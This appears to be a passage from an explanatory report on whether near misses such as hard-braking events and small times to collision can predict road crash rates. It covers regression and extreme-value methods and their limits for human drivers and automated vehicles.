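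If a risk factor changes the ratio of near-crashes to crashes, counting the two together biases the estimate of its effect. For example, if a distraction triples crashes but raises near-crashes by only half, and there are normally 11 near-crashes for every crash, the combined count rises by a factor of (3 + 11 × 1.5) / 12 ≈ 1.6. Guo and colleagues found that adding near-crashes lowered the estimated effect of every risk factor they assessed. They argue that the estimate is still useful as a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a distraction is dangerous, but it can't predict how many crashes the distraction will cause.

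One way to infer crash rates from near misses is to estimate the ratio of crashes to near misses instead of assuming that it is constant. *Crashes and crash-surrogate events* predicts this ratio from the circumstances of each event, and its predicted crash frequencies agreed reasonably well with the observed ones. However, the data included only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes, so almost any sensible model would have passed this test.

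### Hard braking and crashes in California and Virginia

Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google Research, tested the link between near misses and crash rates in *From Lagging to Leading*, using about 166,000 road segments with 1.7 million police-reported crashes. The near misses were hard-braking events, which Android Auto, Google's in-car phone software, detects from wheel speed while a driver is using navigation. An event counts if the deceleration exceeds a preset threshold, which the paper does not give. The researchers divided the number of events on each segment by the distance the monitored vehicles had driven there.

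They then fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for crash counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. It predicts each segment's crashes from its traffic, length and hard-braking rate, and the published results also adjust for road type, number of lanes, changes in the number of lanes, ramps and how much the road turns. The abstract also mentions speed profile and slope, but neither has a coefficient in the results.

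The hard-braking coefficient was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, both statistically significant. The model uses the logarithm of the hard-braking rate. If this is the natural logarithm, a segment with ten times the hard-braking rate of an otherwise similar one has a crash rate 70% higher in Virginia and 5% higher in California. The California effect is tiny, and it is statistically significant because the sample has 100,000 segments.

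If crashes were proportional to hard braking, as a stable ratio implies, the coefficient would be 1. Both estimates are far below that. Noise may explain some of the shortfall, because a rate measured over a short period on a quiet road is inaccurate, which flattens the estimated relationship. The paper also does not explain how the regression treated segments without any hard braking, since zero has no logarithm.

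Dividing the average hard-braking rate by the average crash rate gives a rough ratio for each kind of road.

| Road type | Hard-braking events per crash, California | Hard-braking events per crash, Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Local roads | 4,000 | 2,900 |
| Arterial roads | 4,300 | 3,700 |
| Highways with level junctions | 3,200 | 300 |
| Controlled-access highways | 600 | 1,400 |

The figure of 300 depends on a rate that is a tenth of the Californian one and may be a misprint. Without that rate, the ratio still varies sevenfold, so the number of hard-braking events that corresponds to one crash a year on a freeway would correspond to far less than one a year on a city street.

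The paper's case study is a short stretch of California freeway between two ramps, where US-101 meets another freeway. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its hard-braking rate is over 70 times the average for the state's freeways. In the paper's model, that much hard braking raises the expected crash rate by only 9%, while the presence of a ramp multiplies it by 3.5. An engineer could therefore have identified the site from the ramps on a map, without the braking data.

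The crash and hard-braking data also come from different periods. The crashes span a decade, while the hard-braking data come from September 2025 and the traffic volumes from two recent months of Google Maps data. The study therefore shows that roads with more hard braking now tend to have had more crashes in the past. If a state rebuilt a dangerous junction in 2022, most of its recorded crashes would predate the new layout, but all of its hard-braking data would come after it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch limits the result to factors that change slowly, such as road design and local driving habits. A stronger test would use one year's hard braking to predict the next year's crashes, and check whether those predictions were more accurate than ones based on earlier crashes.

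Hard braking turned up on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did, so it is probably most useful on roads that have too few crashes to be ranked any other way. But hard-braking data include only drivers who reacted, so a road where people crash without braking could look safe.

### From the smallest TTCs to a crash rate

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates how often events worse than any on record will happen. It can be applied to traffic by treating a crash as a near miss whose time to collision (TTC) reached zero. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that the method needs neither crash data nor a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes, because it estimates crash risk from how the observed near misses vary.

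One common version, called peaks over threshold, starts with every encounter whose minimum TTC fell below a threshold u. For each encounter, y = u − minimum TTC measures how far it went past the threshold. For a strict enough threshold, the share of these encounters that go further than y approximately follows

share = (1 + ξ·y/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ and shape ξ come from fitting the formula to the data. Setting y = u gives the share that reach a TTC of zero.

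Suppose cameras at a junction record 500 encounters below 1.5 s and no crashes in 100 hours. At that rate, there would be 43,800 such encounters a year. If the generalized Pareto fit gives σ = 0.4 s and ξ = −0.25, the share that end in a crash is (1 − 0.25 × 1.5 / 0.4)⁴ = 0.0625⁴, or about 15 in a million. The estimated crash rate is then 0.67 a year.

The table repeats the calculation for slightly different shapes, adjusting σ so that the average encounter stays the same.

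| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Encounters below 0.5 s, out of 500 | Predicted crashes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.384 s | 13 | 22 |
| −0.25 | 0.400 s | 10 | 0.67 |
| −0.30 | 0.416 s | 7 | 0 |

In the last row, the fitted curve ends before TTC reaches zero, so the model treats crashes as impossible. The data can't distinguish between these rows, because 7, 10 and 13 encounters differ by no more than chance would produce. With 500 encounters, the standard error of ξ is about 0.03, so all three shapes are plausible. More video would narrow the range of plausible shapes, but would not show that the curve keeps its shape below the smallest TTC on record. *Simulating the Unseen* raises this objection, calling the assumptions about the tail strong and hard to verify. They are especially doubtful if, as in the 100-Car crashes, the worst outcomes involve drivers who never reacted, since their encounters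 may follow a different curve.

Crash rates predicted from near misses can only be checked by comparing them with real crashes. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* did this with data from a 250,000 km field test and found that the estimates for rear-end collisions agreed reasonably well with crash statistics.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared crash forecasts with police records at five signalized junctions in Leeds, England. They simulated the morning peak hour five times at each junction, using a driving model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic, and fitted the formula to the smallest two-dimensional TTCs. When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the five forecasts, the results for all five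 junctions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the police figures. When they pooled the five hours and fitted once, the results for only three junctions did. At one junction, where the police had recorded one crash a year, pooling the same simulated conflicts lowered the forecast from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01.

Those intervals are wide because the junctions had only one to eight crashes each in three years. The average error of the separate forecasts was 0.61 crashes a year. Guessing one crash a year at every junction would have given an average error of 0.53 and fallen within four of the five intervals. The formula also scales the result to all 8,760 hours of the year, which assumes that traffic is equally busy at every hour. Still, the method got the right order of magnitude without any crash data, which would be useful for unbuilt junctions. Forecasts based on conflicts from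 a conventional rule-based simulator with default settings were all either invalid or zero. Scaling up the learned model's own simulated crashes gave forecasts ranging from zero to 47,304 crashes a year.

*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) applies another version, which uses the smallest TTC in each short stretch of data, to automated-vehicle recordings from 28 sites along a Miami boulevard. For conflicts between vehicles, it reports a ROC-AUC of 0.89 on road segments and 0.82 at intersections. But it defines crash risk as the probability that TTC falls below a critical threshold, so these scores do not show that the model predicts actual crashes.

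### When the driver is a machine

Tafidis and Pirdavani (2023), in *Application of surrogate safety measures in higher levels of automated vehicles*, reviewed 17 simulation studies that together used 11 surrogate safety measures. They concluded that the measures are suitable for comparing the relative safety of automated vehicles, but that some do not account for these vehicles' shorter headways and faster reactions, and so may raise false alarms. They found no comparisons between measures and could not assess the measures' validity against crash records.

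A machine that reacts quickly can brake later than a person, which inflates near-miss counts as well as setting off alarms. If it routinely starts braking at a TTC of 1.2 s when it closes on a queue at 8 m/s, every such approach counts as a serious conflict under the Swedish 1.5 s threshold, even though it could start braking at 8 m/s² 0.7 s later and still avoid contact. A fleet that drove like this could report thousands of near misses with hardly any crashes.

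Lowering the threshold to suit automated cars only partly solves the problem, because the driver behind is usually still human. An automated car that brakes late and hard gives that driver less time to react, and a measure that covers only the road ahead leaves out the TTC between the two cars. A count of hard braking also misses cases where the software fails to detect an obstacle and so never brakes.

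Automated vehicles and human drivers also have different kinds of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares mandatory crash reports from American operators of automated vehicles with a national sample of police-reported crashes, for 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from the operators' accounts, and could check the single-vehicle category against other fields in the reports, so that result is more reliable than the one for turning crashes.

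The ratio of crashes to near misses among human drivers is unlikely to fit autonomous vehicles. When an autonomous vehicle closes in on the vehicle ahead, the chance of a crash may be much smaller than when a human driver does. When a human driver closes in on an autonomous vehicle from behind, the outcome depends mostly on that driver, so the human ratio might hold.

Adding up different kinds of near miss can make a fleet appear safer when it would have more severe crashes. Suppose that human drivers have 900 rear-end near-crashes and 100 lane-departure near-crashes over some distance, and that there is 1 severe crash per 1,000 rear-end near-crashes and 20 per 1,000 lane-departure near-crashes. That makes 2.9 severe crashes. An automated fleet has 300 rear-end and 150 lane-departure near-crashes over the same distance. Its total is 55% lower, but at the same rates it would have 3.3 severe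 crashes, an increase of 14%. *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment* (2025) warns of this kind of error and proposes a separate multiplier for each type of scenario. Those multipliers still have to be estimated, and ones based on human driving may be wrong for automated vehicles.

Robotaxi crash records are now long enough to begin checking whether near misses predict crash rates. Waymo's robotaxis had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS). Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, ranging from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A researcher with Waymo's sensor logs could test whether near misses were also rarest in Phoenix relative to human driving. American rules require operators to report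 crashes but not near misses, and published comparisons of a robotaxi fleet's near misses with its crashes are hard to find.

Such a test would also provide little evidence about deaths. At the American average of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths in 50 million miles, too few for a comparison. Near misses would be most valuable for estimating the risk of fatal crashes, but there are fewer fatal crashes than any other kind to check them against.
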